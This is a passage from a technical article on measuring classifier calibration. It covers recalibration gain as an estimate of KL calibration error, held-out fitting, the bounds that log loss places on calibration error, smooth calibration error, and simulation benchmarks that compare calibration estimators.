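$$\text{KL calibration error}=\text{log loss of } f-\min_g\,\text{log loss of } g(f)$$

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) proved this for all proper scoring rules and any number of classes. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) has a three-line proof much like the one above. In words, a model's KL calibration error equals its recalibration gain, which is the amount by which the best possible recalibration would reduce its log loss.

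Less perfect recalibration recovers only part of it. The table shows several functions applied to the 0.65/0.75 forecasts, each fitted as well as its type allows with unlimited data:

| Recalibration function | 0.65 becomes | 0.75 becomes | Log loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.6289 | 0 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.6271 | 0.0018 |
| Observed frequency in each of five bins | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.6109 | 0.0180 |
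| Best function that never reverses the order | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.6109 | 0.0180 |
| Observed frequency in each of ten bins | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.6049 | 0.0240 |

Temperature scaling does badly here because it can only make all the forecasts more extreme or all of them less extreme, while correcting this model requires raising one group and lowering the other. But when a model is overconfident in all its forecasts, as neural networks often are, a single temperature removes much of the error.

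In the five-bin row, the binned calibration error is exactly 0, yet the recalibration gain is 0.0180. The gain compares the log loss of the original predictions, each scored at its own value, with the log loss of predicting 0.70 for everyone, so errors of opposite sign don't cancel. Wide bins still hide some of the miscalibration, because assigning one prediction to the whole bin can't swap the two groups' predictions, as full recalibration would.

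### Fitting the function on other data

In practice the analyst has to fit $g$ to a finite sample, and it matters a great deal which sample. Suppose the analyst fits $g$ on one set of cases and measures the gain on a separate test set. The test labels had no influence on $g$, so for the purposes of the test it is a fixed function. Subtracting the log loss of $g(S)$ from that of $S$ cancels the entropy terms and leaves

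$$E[\text{gain from } g]=\text{KL calibration error}-E\big[\mathrm{KL}(c(S)\,\|\,g(S))\big]$$

The divergence is never negative, so the expected gain never exceeds the KL calibration error. The difference between the two is exactly the KL calibration error that remains after recalibration. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that the bound also holds with cross-validation. The analyst divides the test set into folds, fits $g$ on all but one, measures the gain on the fold left out, repeats this for each fold, and averages the gains, so every case contributes to the estimate.

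If the analyst fits $g$ on the same labels that measure the gain, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's predictions fall into ten bins of 100 cases each, and the analyst replaces every prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. The log loss on those 1,000 cases falls by about 0.005 nats on average, because the observed frequencies fit the chance variation in the labels, but the loss on new cases rises by about the same amount. For $B$ bins and $n$ cases, the change is roughly $B/(2n)$ in either direction. The model's true miscalibration is zero, so fitting on the test labels overstates it, while measuring on held-out data understates it.

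The split of Hallenbeck's table above has the same flaw, because it used observed frequencies from the same days it scored. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with those 123 forecasts would have shown a gain of about 0.03 by chance, so the actual gain of 0.009 is no evidence of miscalibration. The binned error suggested the same.

Measuring the gain on the fitting data is nevertheless common. Ferrer and Ramos trace the idea of recalibration gain to 2006 work on speaker verification, which fitted the best order-preserving function to the test data. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses this kind of fit to split the Brier score, but only as a description, because the fit can be optimistic on finite samples. Ferrer and Ramos argue for held-out data. They add that a held-out gain has a practical meaning even if $g$ is poor, because it is the improvement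 the developer would get by adding that $g$ to the system.

The estimate is a lower bound only in expectation, so a single estimate can be too high by chance. With 1,000 test cases, the gain of 0.0240 in the table has a standard error of about 0.007. This is about half the standard error of the log loss itself, because both log losses use the same labels and much of the noise cancels. Held-out estimates can also be negative. Reporting those as zero makes each of them more accurate, since a calibration error can't be negative, but the result is no longer a lower bound in expectation. For a perfectly calibrated model, the positive estimates stay and the negative ones become zero, so the average is above zero. Berta and colleagues show that the excess is at most one standard deviation of the original estimate.

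If a bin contained no events when the analyst fitted $g$, its recalibrated prediction is 0, and a single event in that bin in the test set makes the log loss infinite. The lower bound is then minus infinity, which is valid but useless. The analyst can avoid this by keeping the recalibrated predictions slightly away from 0 and 1.

### Bins replaced by a recalibration function

The analyst still has to choose a recalibration function instead of bins, and the estimate can depend heavily on that choice. In the table above, it is 0.0018 with temperature scaling and 0.0240 with ten bins, for the same predictions. The binned error is a special case of this approach. Ferrer and Ramos point out that it amounts to recalibrating with the observed frequency in each bin, fitted on the test data, and then measuring how far the predictions moved.

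We can use held-out log loss to make the new choice, which is a large advantage. In the formula for the expected gain, the KL calibration error is the same for every $g$, so a higher expected gain means that $g$ is closer to the calibration map and the estimate is closer to the truth. A simple function still misses complicated patterns of miscalibration, and a flexible one still fits noise, but both faults lower the expected gain on held-out data. When two held-out gains differ by more than chance would explain, the larger is the better estimate. We can't compare binned errors this way, because their two faults push the estimate in opposite directions.

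Berta and colleagues used this rule to choose a recalibration function for their estimator. They compared candidates on 149 yes-or-no classifiers for tabular data, using five folds and the Brier score instead of log loss. Recalibration with ten bins came last, whether the bins had equal width or equal mass. The method with the best average rank first applies temperature scaling, then corrects the remaining miscalibration with an ensemble of small decision trees. This comparison doesn't show how close such estimates come to the true calibration error, since testing that requires data where the true error is known.

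An analyst who tries twenty functions and reports the largest gain will tend to pick one that happened to do well on those test cases, so the final figure should come from cases not used to choose the function. If no candidate can represent the real pattern, the largest gain may still be far below the true calibration error. With the thin stripes around 0.5, any function fitted to a finite sample would show a gain of about zero or less, even though the true KL calibration error is 0.693. The impossibility results of the previous section still hold, but the failure is now always an underestimate.

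Popordanoska and colleagues instead estimate the calibration map with a kernel and insert the estimate into the formula for the KL calibration error. Their estimator converges to the true value as the amount of data grows, but the user must choose a bandwidth and has no guarantee of whether the result is too high or too low.

### From nats to probability gaps

Recalibration gain in log loss measures the KL calibration error, which is not the quantity that binned error estimates. For small gaps the divergence is roughly

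$$\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,s)\approx\frac{(c-s)^2}{2\,c\,(1-c)}$$

so halving every gap cuts the KL calibration error to about a quarter, while the absolute calibration error only halves. The position on the scale matters too. Predicting 1% for an event that happens 2% of the time costs about twenty times as many nats as predicting 50% for one that happens 51% of the time, though both gaps are 0.01. Whether the extra weight near 0 and 1 is desirable depends on the use. It probably is for rare disasters.

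No proper scoring rule that treats all predictions alike has the absolute gap as its calibration part. Berta and colleagues prove this and then get around it by letting the scoring rule change with the original prediction. For yes-or-no labels their estimate becomes very simple. Fit $g$ on other data, take each test case's label minus its prediction, reverse the sign if $g$ lowered that prediction, and average:

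$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{sign}\big(g(s_i)-s_i\big)\,(y_i-s_i)$$

The estimate's expected value never exceeds the absolute calibration error, and equals it whenever $g$ moves every miscalibrated prediction in the right direction, no matter how far. For the 0.65/0.75 forecasts, a constant $g$ of 0.70 raises the first group and lowers the second, so the estimate is the full 0.10. Temperature scaling lowers both groups, which is the wrong direction for the first, so the estimate is 0.

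## When a higher likelihood proves better calibration

A forecaster can have a much higher log-likelihood than another and still be worse calibrated. Suppose two forecasters answer the same yes-or-no questions. One is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, with a log loss of 0.673 nats. The other is always right but always claims 75% confidence. Its log loss is lower, at 0.288 nats, but its absolute calibration error is 0.25.

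The first forecaster's loss is all refinement loss, while the second's is all miscalibration. The second forecaster could become perfectly calibrated by deliberately answering a quarter of the questions wrong while still claiming 75% confidence, but the log loss would then rise from 0.288 to 0.562.

Even among models with the same accuracy, a higher likelihood does not prove better calibration. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time in one group of cases and 60% of the time in another group of the same size. One model predicts 0.9 and 0.6 for the two groups, and another predicts 0.75 in every case. Both are perfectly calibrated, and both have an accuracy of 75% because they give the event a probability above 0.5 in every case. Yet the first model has a log loss of 0.499 and the second has a log loss of 0.562.

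One test works for any two models, but it is weak because it requires a difference in log loss that serious competitors rarely have. A model's KL calibration error is at most its log loss, and at least its log loss minus the entropy of the base rate. If model A's log loss minus that entropy is larger than model B's log loss, B has the lower KL calibration error. For example, with a base rate of 50%, a model with a log loss of 0.2 has a lower KL calibration error than any model with a log loss above 0.893.

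### Post-processing one model

The inference from likelihood to calibration is much safer when both sets of predictions come from the same model. Take a model $f$ and apply a fixed function $h$ to its predictions. Write $L$ for expected log loss, $K$ for KL calibration error and $R$ for refinement loss. Since $L = K + R$ both before and after post-processing, subtracting gives

$$K(f) - K(h\circ f) = \big[L(f) - L(h\circ f)\big] + \big[R(h\circ f) - R(f)\big]$$

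The second bracket is never negative. The function $h$ treats all cases with the same prediction alike, so it can merge groups of cases but cannot split them. Suppose it merges two groups with true frequencies $c_1$ and $c_2$, which make up shares $w$ and $1-w$ of the merged group. The merged group has a true frequency of $wc_1 + (1-w)c_2$. Entropy is a concave function, so

$$H\big(wc_1 + (1-w)c_2\big) \ge wH(c_1) + (1-w)H(c_2)$$

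Merging therefore never lowers the refinement loss. So if post-processing lowers a model's expected log loss, it lowers the KL calibration error by at least as much. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* gives the corresponding result about merging for any number of classes and for a family of losses that includes log loss and the Brier score.

Replacing the earlier 0.65/0.75 forecasts with 0.70, for example, lowered the log loss by 0.0180 and the KL calibration error by 0.0240.

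If $h$ is one-to-one, it keeps different predictions different, so the two falls are equal. Temperature scaling of a yes-or-no model is one-to-one at any temperature. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) uses this equality to measure how much a recalibration method has helped. The paper also argues that recalibration methods ought to be one-to-one and that preserving accuracy is not enough, because a method can preserve accuracy and reach perfect calibration while returning only a few distinct values, which loses much of the information in the model's original predictions.

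With more than two classes, the rule applies to the whole list of probabilities, while the usual binned error measures only the top class. Suppose a model gives three classes 60%, 39% and 1%, while the true frequencies are 60%, 20% and 20%. Its top-class confidence is exactly right. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 changes the predictions to about 52%, 42% and 7%. The log loss falls from 1.416 to 1.113, and the calibration of the full list improves by the same 0.303 nats, but the top-class confidence is now too low by 0.08. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* proves that the KL calibration error of the top class never exceeds that of the full list, so an upper limit on the full error also applies to the top class, although an improvement in the full error may not.

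### Better calibration with a lower likelihood

The converse of the rule is false, because post-processing can improve calibration and still raise the log loss. For the earlier two groups, with true frequencies of 0.9 and 0.6, a model that predicts 0.75 for the first and 0.55 for the second has a log loss of 0.538 and an absolute calibration error of 0.100. Replacing every prediction with the base rate, 0.75, reduces the calibration error to zero but raises the log loss to 0.562. The log loss rises because the refinement loss increases by 0.063, while the KL calibration error falls by only 0.039.

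The same trick works with many classes, where it is harder to notice. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* describes a method that keeps the model's top class for every input but replaces its confidence with the model's overall accuracy, estimated on held-out data. The accuracy does not change and the top-class calibration error falls almost to zero, so the method looks excellent if a report gives only those two numbers. The trick does show up in the log loss, including for real image classifiers.

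If a one-to-one function raises the likelihood, it also lowers the KL calibration error. Binned error instead estimates the absolute calibration error, and a one-to-one function can lower one of these errors while raising the other.

### Likelihood and the absolute gap

The table compares calibrated predictions for the same two groups with versions whose logits are doubled or halved. Doubling makes the model overconfident and halving makes it underconfident. All three versions have the same refinement loss.

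| Predictions | Group at 90% | Group at 60% | Log loss | KL calibration error | Absolute calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.499 | 0 | 0 | 0.165 |
| Logits doubled | 0.988 | 0.692 | 0.572 | 0.073 | 0.090 | 0.173 |
| Logits halved | 0.750 | 0.551 | 0.538 | 0.039 | 0.100 | 0.177 |

The overconfident version has the smaller absolute calibration error but the higher log loss. Most of its extra loss comes from the first group, where the event fails to happen in one case out of ten. Each of those cases adds 4.4 nats of loss at a prediction of 0.988, compared with 2.3 at the correct prediction of 0.9. The underconfident version is off by more in that group, but it predicts too low, which adds less loss there than predicting too high.

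When two versions have equal refinement, log loss ranks them perfectly by KL calibration error but only roughly by absolute calibration error. Here, the version with the higher likelihood is the wrong choice for a user who cares about the average gap in percentage points.

The Brier score agrees with the absolute error in this table, but it doesn't always. A model that is off by 0.15 in half of its cases and 0.05 in the other half has a smaller average gap than a model that is off by 0.105 everywhere (0.100 against 0.105). But its average squared gap is larger (0.0125 against 0.0110), so at equal refinement it has the worse Brier score.

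Switching to another proper scoring rule would not help, because none has the absolute gap as its calibration part. Ferrer and Ramos explain that, under every proper scoring rule, a forecaster who must give one prediction for a mixture of cases gets the best expected score by predicting the average of their true frequencies. If three equally common kinds of case have true frequencies of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the event happens in 30% of all cases, so every proper scoring rule favours a constant forecast of 0.3. The average absolute gap, however, is smallest at the median frequency, 0.1, where it is 0.200, compared with 0.267 at a forecast of 0.3. A score built on absolute gaps would therefore reward the forecaster for saying 10% about something that happens 30% of the time. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* shows that, among the usual powers of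 the gap, only the square corresponds to a proper scoring rule of the ordinary kind.

### How much absolute error a log loss allows

Log loss does limit the absolute calibration error, even though it cannot rank models by it. The standard tool is Pinsker's inequality, which for yes-or-no events is

$$\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,s) \ge 2(c-s)^2$$

To prove it, hold $c$ fixed and differentiate the difference between the two sides with respect to $s$. The derivative is

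$$(s-c)\left[\frac{1}{s(1-s)} - 4\right]$$

Since $s(1-s)$ is at most 1/4, the bracket is never negative. The difference therefore shrinks to zero as $s$ rises to $c$, and grows again as $s$ rises further.

Pinsker's inequality means that each gap is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The square root is concave, so the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average:

$$E\,|c(S)-S| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\,E\big[\mathrm{KL}(c(S)\,\|\,S)\big]} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\,E[\text{log loss}]}$$

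The last step holds because the KL calibration error is only part of the log loss, so a model with an expected log loss of 0.02 has an absolute calibration error of at most 0.10. *RankSEG* (2022), a paper on image segmentation, combines the same two inequalities to bound a stricter error, the average distance between the predicted and true label probabilities of each pixel. Its bound uses the amount by which the model's log loss exceeds that of the best possible model.

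When the total log loss is all we know, a more direct argument gives a better limit. The distance between a prediction and its label is $1 - p_i(y_i)$, where $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. Inside a bin, errors can cancel but they cannot add up to more than the sum of these distances. The binned calibration error is therefore at most one minus the average of $p_i(y_i)$. The average of a set of probabilities is never less than the exponential of their average logarithm, so on any test set, with any bins,

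$$\text{binned calibration error} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(y_i) \;\le\; 1 - e^{-\text{log loss}}$$

The same limit applies to the true absolute calibration error, with the expected log loss in the exponent. It also applies to the top-class calibration error when there are many classes, because a wrong top class can have a probability of at most one minus that of the true class.

| Log loss | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Direct limit |
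|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.288 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.693 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The forecaster who is always right at 75% confidence reaches the direct limit exactly, so no formula that uses only the log loss can give a tighter one. The limit is useful for easy tasks, where a classifier might have a log loss of 0.02 on a test set. Its binned error on that set is then at most 0.02 for every choice of bins. On hard tasks the limit is too loose to be useful. Hallenbeck's rain forecasts had a log loss of 0.571, which allows a calibration error of up to 0.43, but their binned error was 0.049.

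Pinsker's inequality can give a tighter limit on calibration error than the direct method when we can subtract some of the refinement loss. For the version with halved logits, the direct limit is 0.42. If we knew that 0.499 nats of its 0.538-nat log loss was refinement loss, Pinsker's inequality would give a limit of 0.14, not far above the true calibration error of 0.100. We might know part of the refinement loss if, for example, several people had labelled each case and their disagreement showed how much uncertainty no model could remove.

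A low calibration error puts no such limit on the log loss. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a high log loss through poor refinement, as the 60% forecaster does. The KL calibration error alone can also be very large when the gaps are small. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, whose true frequencies are 0.1 and 0.9. A model predicts $\varepsilon$ for the first kind and $1-\varepsilon$ for the second. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the gaps never exceed 0.1, but the log loss grows without limit. It is 0.47 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 1.38 at one in a million, and every further factor of ten adds 0.23.

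When predictions stay away from 0 and 1, the squared gap between a prediction $s$ and the outcome's actual frequency $c$ at that prediction also limits the KL divergence, which is at most $(c-s)^2/(s(1-s))$. If all predictions lie between 0.01 and 0.99, the KL calibration error is at most about 101 times the average squared gap. This limit is loose, since gaps of 0.05 would allow an error of a quarter of a nat. Predictions near 0 and 1 cause trouble because log loss is unbounded. For bounded proper scoring rules, as Gopalan and colleagues recall, the absolute calibration error limits how much any post-processing can improve the score.

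### When training for likelihood gives calibration

Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss, and many people therefore expect them to be calibrated. As an example, Błasiok and colleagues quote the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library. The guide describes logistic regression as well calibrated by default because it optimises log loss directly.

The counterexample has one input, $x$. Half the cases have label 0 and values of $x$ spread evenly from −3 to 1. The other half have label 1 and values spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 when $x$ is below −1, 0.5 when $x$ is between −1 and 1, and 1 when $x$ is above 1. Logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve to these probabilities. The curve with the lowest log loss rises from 0.19 at $x=-1$ to 0.81 at $x=1$, although the true probability is 0.5 throughout that range. Its log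 loss is about 0.424 and its absolute calibration error is about 0.12.

A constant prediction of 0.5 is also a logistic regression, with a weight of zero on $x$. It is perfectly calibrated and has a log loss of 0.693. Training for likelihood rightly moves the model away from this calibrated solution, because the S-shaped curve is much more informative. Temperature scaling cannot then fix the calibration. Rescaling the logits gives another logistic regression, and training has already found the one with the lowest log loss. A step function of the predictions that returns 0, 0.5 or 1 would reduce the log loss to 0.347.

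If no function of a model's predictions can lower its expected log loss, then its KL calibration error is zero, even if the model is far from the best possible one. Decision trees nearly meet this condition by construction, since post-processing a tree's predictions only changes the numbers on its leaves, and training can choose those numbers freely. Neural networks cannot represent every function of their outputs, so Błasiok and colleagues ask what follows if *gentle* post-processing cannot lower the loss by much.

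They measure the result with the smooth calibration error:

$$\text{smCE} = \max_{\eta}\; E\big[(Y-S)\,\eta(S)\big]$$

The maximum is over weight functions $\eta$ whose values and slopes both stay between −1 and 1. Without the restriction on slope, the best weights would be +1 wherever the model predicts too low and −1 wherever it predicts too high, which would give the absolute calibration error. The restriction forces nearby predictions to have similar weights. If a model is 0.10 too low everywhere, its smooth calibration error is 0.10. For the 0.65/0.75 forecasts, which are off by 0.10 in opposite directions, the two weights can differ by at most 0.10, so the smooth calibration error is only 0.005. The measure is lenient, but it does not jump when predictions change slightly. According to Gopalan and colleagues, it also matches, within a factor of two, the smallest average change to predictions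 and labels that would make them calibrated.

The post-processing gap is the largest fall in loss that a gentle adjustment can bring, where gentle means replacing $s$ with $s + \eta(s)$ for a function $\eta$ of the same kind. For the Brier score, expanding the square connects the two quantities:

$$E\big[(Y-S-\eta(S))^2\big] = E\big[(Y-S)^2\big] - 2E\big[(Y-S)\eta(S)\big] + E\big[\eta(S)^2\big]$$

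The fall in loss is $2E[(Y-S)\eta(S)] - E[\eta(S)^2]$, which is at most twice the smooth calibration error. For a lower limit, take the $\eta$ that attains the smooth calibration error and shrink it by that same factor. The fall is then at least the square of the smooth calibration error, which gives

$$\text{smCE}^2 \;\le\; \text{post-processing gap} \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}$$

For the 0.65/0.75 forecasts, the best gentle adjustment moves both to 0.70 and lowers the Brier score by 0.0075, which is between the limits of 0.000025 and 0.01.

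The same definition fails for log loss. In the example with predictions of $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, the gap in log loss grows without limit while the smooth calibration error stays near 0.05. Błasiok and colleagues solve this by adjusting the logits instead of the probabilities, by at most 4 in either direction. They also define the smooth calibration error on the logit scale, with weights whose slope is at most 1/4. If $e$ is this second version of the error, then

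$$2e^2 \;\le\; \text{post-processing gap in log loss} \;\le\; 4e$$

The ordinary smooth calibration error is never larger than $e$, so it is at most $\sqrt{\text{gap}/2}$, which has the same form as Pinsker's bound. For example, if no gentle adjustment of the logits can lower a model's expected log loss by more than 0.02, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.10. An appendix to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends this kind of result to many classes.

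These limits apply only to gentle post-processing. The earlier model, which predicts 0.49 for cases where the event never happens and 0.51 for cases where it always does, has a smooth calibration error of 0.0049, but changing 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1 lowers its log loss from 0.673 to zero. Gopalan and colleagues show that the same can happen with bounded proper scoring rules at any level of smooth calibration error above zero. Adding a little random noise to the predictions before using them partly protects against this. The user then loses little compared with nearby calibrated predictions, though the extra loss can be of the order of the square root of the smooth calibration error.

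### From optimal training to real training

Błasiok and colleagues argue that a trained network is likely to have a small post-processing gap because a few extra layers could carry out any gentle adjustment of its output. If such an adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, further training or a slightly deeper network should already have made it. This argument doesn't cover logistic regression, which has no layers to add, so it is consistent with the counterexample.

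However, calibration depends on the loss on new data. Older image classifiers could fit small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to how much post-processing could still reduce the loss on test images. Błasiok and colleagues think this explains why Guo and colleagues found such networks overconfident, and why models trained on huge datasets are often better calibrated. The explanation is plausible but heuristic, as they admit, because they have no proof that the usual training methods reach the required kind of optimum.

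A bound on calibration error has been proved for an idealised form of training that minimises expected loss plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the model's complexity. The proof assumes that the family of models contains every gentle post-processing of its members, and that post-processing adds at most 1 to a model's complexity. If gentle post-processing could lower the trained model's Brier score by more than $\lambda$, the post-processed model would have a lower total, and training would have produced it instead. The post-processing gap is therefore at most $\lambda$, and the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

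*L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) extends this to training on a finite sample with an ordinary squared penalty on the size of the fitted function. On the training data, the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda + \text{optimisation error}}$, where the optimisation error is how far training stopped from the true minimum. For new data, the bound has extra terms that shrink as the sample grows and increase with the richness of the model family.

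The assumption that the family contains its own post-processings is demanding. Fujisawa and Futami check it for kernel methods, which build a prediction from similarities to the training cases. It holds for the Laplace kernel, a common similarity function, when there is one input variable. It fails for the Laplace kernel with several input variables and for the equally common Gaussian kernel with any number. They still prove a bound in those cases, but it shrinks more slowly, like $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.

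The single-input case is useful because recalibrating a yes-or-no model involves only one input, the model's own score. But the guarantee is very loose at ordinary sample sizes. With the Laplace kernel, 10,000 cases and $\lambda = 0.01$, one of its terms alone is 3, though smooth calibration error can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about nine million cases. The result shows which quantities matter and in which direction, but an analyst still has to measure a particular model's calibration.

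In their experiments, as the penalty in kernel logistic regression becomes extremely large, the model ends up predicting the base rate for everyone, and its smooth calibration error and binned error both approach zero.

### Conditions for the inference

A lower log loss on a test set is good evidence of better calibration under these conditions:

- The new predictions are a fixed function of the old ones. If the function is one-to-one, the expected fall in log loss is exactly the fall in KL calibration error, and otherwise it is a lower limit. Two separately trained models don't qualify, even with equal accuracy.
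- The analyst fitted the function on other data and computed both log losses on the same held-out cases.
- The conclusion is about KL calibration error, and with many classes about the full list of probabilities. The absolute or top-class error may have moved the other way.
- The fall is several times its paired standard error, which is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences in log loss divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Correcting the halved logits lowers the expected log loss by 0.039. With 1,000 test cases the paired standard error is 0.008. If the analyst had measured the two log losses on separate sets of 1,000 cases, the standard error of the difference would have been 0.019, and the same improvement would have been only about two standard errors from zero.

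## Tests on data with a known calibration error

Researchers can't check an estimate of calibration error on ordinary test data, because the true calibration map is unknown. They therefore choose a map, draw labels from it, and compare each estimate with the error that the map implies. How well the results apply to real models depends on where the map comes from.

### The bias of binned error

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) derived calibration maps from the outputs of ten trained image classifiers on three datasets. They kept only the confidence in the top class and whether that class was right. They then fitted two smooth curves to each set of outputs, one for how often each confidence occurs and one for the calibration map. They calculated the true error by integration and could draw any number of artificial test sets from the curves.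 An estimator's bias is its average over these test sets minus the true error. They measured error as the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, rather than the mean absolute gap.

The binned error was too high in some settings and too low in others, and the number of bins with the least bias grew with the size of the test set. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. With 15 equal-width bins and 5,000 cases, the estimate for such a model could still be 2 percentage points too high. With 200 cases, a binned error of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed. Equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins on all three datasets. These networks make most of their predictions with very high confidence, so most predictions fall into the top equal-width bin.

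Berta and colleagues show that some bias is unavoidable, using a model that always predicts 0.5. If the event has a true frequency of $\theta$, a particular sequence of $n$ labels with $k$ events has probability $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. The expected value of any estimator is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so it is a polynomial in $\theta$. The true error, $|\theta - 0.5|$, is not a polynomial because it has a corner at 0.5, so no estimator can be right on average for every $\theta$.

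Roelofs and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing the number of bins, the monotonic sweep. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time as long as the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next. They reasoned that a sensible model's calibration map rises, so a fall means that the bins have become small enough for noise to show. Over the simulated test sets, the sweep had a mean absolute bias of 0.347, compared with 0.504 for the debiased estimator with 15 equal-mass bins, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the squared gaps. (The paper gives no unit, but these are probably percentage points.) For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator had the smaller bias. Four bins or fewer would have been best for those models, and the sweep selected a poor number.

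This test favored the sweep because every calibration map in it was a rising curve. On the earlier 0.65/0.75 forecasts, the observed frequency falls from 75% in the first of two equal-mass bins to 65% in the second, so the sweep goes back to a single bin and returns a calibration error of 0 instead of 0.10. The fitted curves also matched the real networks only roughly. For the four CIFAR-10 networks, the real outputs had binned errors of 6.1% to 6.7%, while the simulated ones averaged 8.1% to 8.8%.

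A further simulation measured how large a calibration error must be for a test set to reveal it. With confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, even with the sweep. In that simulation, an error of 2% means predictions of 50% come true about 47% of the time. With fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable.

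### Recalibration gain on artificial classes

Recalibration gain has a different weakness, as it can miss the error if the recalibration function is poor. Ferrer and Ramos compared it with binned error on data where they could compute perfectly calibrated predictions. They drew the features of each class from a Gaussian distribution and applied Bayes' rule with those same distributions and the true class frequencies. They then made three miscalibrated versions of these predictions. For the first, they multiplied the log-probabilities by five and renormalised, which made the predictions overconfident. For the second, they assumed the wrong class frequencies, which pushed all the predictions towards the wrong class. The third combined both errors.

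With two classes and 400 cases, the binned error of the perfectly calibrated predictions was above zero, which wrongly suggested a small calibration problem. Recalibrating with observed bin frequencies was no better as a test. When Ferrer and Ramos fitted the frequencies on the test labels, the Brier score of the calibrated predictions improved, although they needed no recalibration. With cross-validation, the score got worse. Recalibrating with only a scale and an offset for the logits worked with either kind of fitting. It produced essentially no gain for the calibrated predictions and a clear gain for all the miscalibrated ones, because two parameters leave little room for fitting the noise in 400 labels.

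It also had an advantage that it wouldn't have on real models. Ferrer and Ramos point out that a scale and an offset can undo both faults exactly.

Temperature scaling multiplies the logits by a constant but adds no offset, so it can't correct wrong class frequencies. In the two-class data, the first class makes up 80% of the cases, but the spoiled predictions are based on a frequency of 10%. This makes the odds for that class too low by a factor of 36 in every case, which is a constant shift on the logit scale.

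Recalibrating with a temperature alone can miss most of the calibration error. Suppose two equally common groups have true frequencies of 80% and 20%, and a wrong assumption about the base rate makes all the odds four times too high. The model then predicts 0.94 and 0.50, and its KL calibration error is 0.154 nats. A temperature of 2 corrects the 0.94 to 0.80, but a prediction of 0.50 stays at 0.50 at every temperature. The average log-likelihood therefore improves by only 0.057 nats, little more than a third of the true error. Recalibration recovers the full 0.154 nats if it also adds an offset to the log-odds.

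Ferrer and Ramos found the same failure with ten classes and 2,000 cases, measuring gains in both log loss and the Brier score. When they recalibrated with a scale and offsets, they attributed over 70% of the spoiled predictions' log loss to miscalibration. Temperature scaling missed much of the error caused by wrong class frequencies. An analyst who tried both methods would have known to trust the one with the larger gain on held-out data.

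### A benchmark built from real classifiers

To get calibration maps more realistic than those from Gaussian classes or smooth fitted curves, Berta and colleagues took 176 yes-or-no classifiers and 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 classes, from eight kinds of model trained on 43 tabular datasets. Each classifier came with two sets of predictions and real labels. On the larger set, with at least 8,000 cases, they made a calibration map by fitting TabICLv2, a general-purpose model for tabular data, to predict the label from the classifier's prediction alone. They applied the map to the other set, which had between 915 and 10,177 cases, and drew new labels at random from the probabilities it returned, so the map is exactly right for these labels. They repeated the draw three times for each classifier.

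No estimator in the comparison uses TabICLv2, so none has an unfair advantage from resembling the truth. The fitted maps contain some noise, which becomes part of the truth and may make them rougher than the maps of real models.

The comparison included 17 estimators for yes-or-no labels. Six, including the usual binned error, measure how far the predictions lie from an estimate of the calibration map. Three measure recalibration gain on the labels used to fit the recalibration function, and eight measure it on held-out labels. The held-out estimates are called V-ECE, and the default version recalibrates with temperature scaling followed by an ensemble of small decision trees.

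For the absolute error, V-ECE uses the signed average from earlier, in which a prediction's gap counts as positive if recalibration moves the prediction in the right direction and negative if not. With many classes, V-ECE applies the same rule to each class's probability and adds up the results. The average also splits into overconfidence, where recalibration moves a prediction towards 0.5, and underconfidence, where it moves a prediction away from 0.5. For the 0.65/0.75 forecasts, each part is 0.05.

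The table shows some of the results for yes-or-no labels in the paper's appendix. A median share of 1 means the typical estimate equals the true error.

| Estimator | Median share of absolute error | Too high | Median share of squared error | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binned error, 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 2.54 | 94% |
| Binned error, 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% | 1.39 | 66% |
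| Debiased binned error | – | – | 0.97 | 45% |
| Distance to a kernel estimate of the map | 2.20 | 97% | 7.05 | 98% |
| Gain on the fitting labels, best order-preserving function | 1.97 | 98% | 4.31 | 99% |
| Held-out gain, 15 equal-width bins | 0.59 | 8% | 0.00 | 2% |
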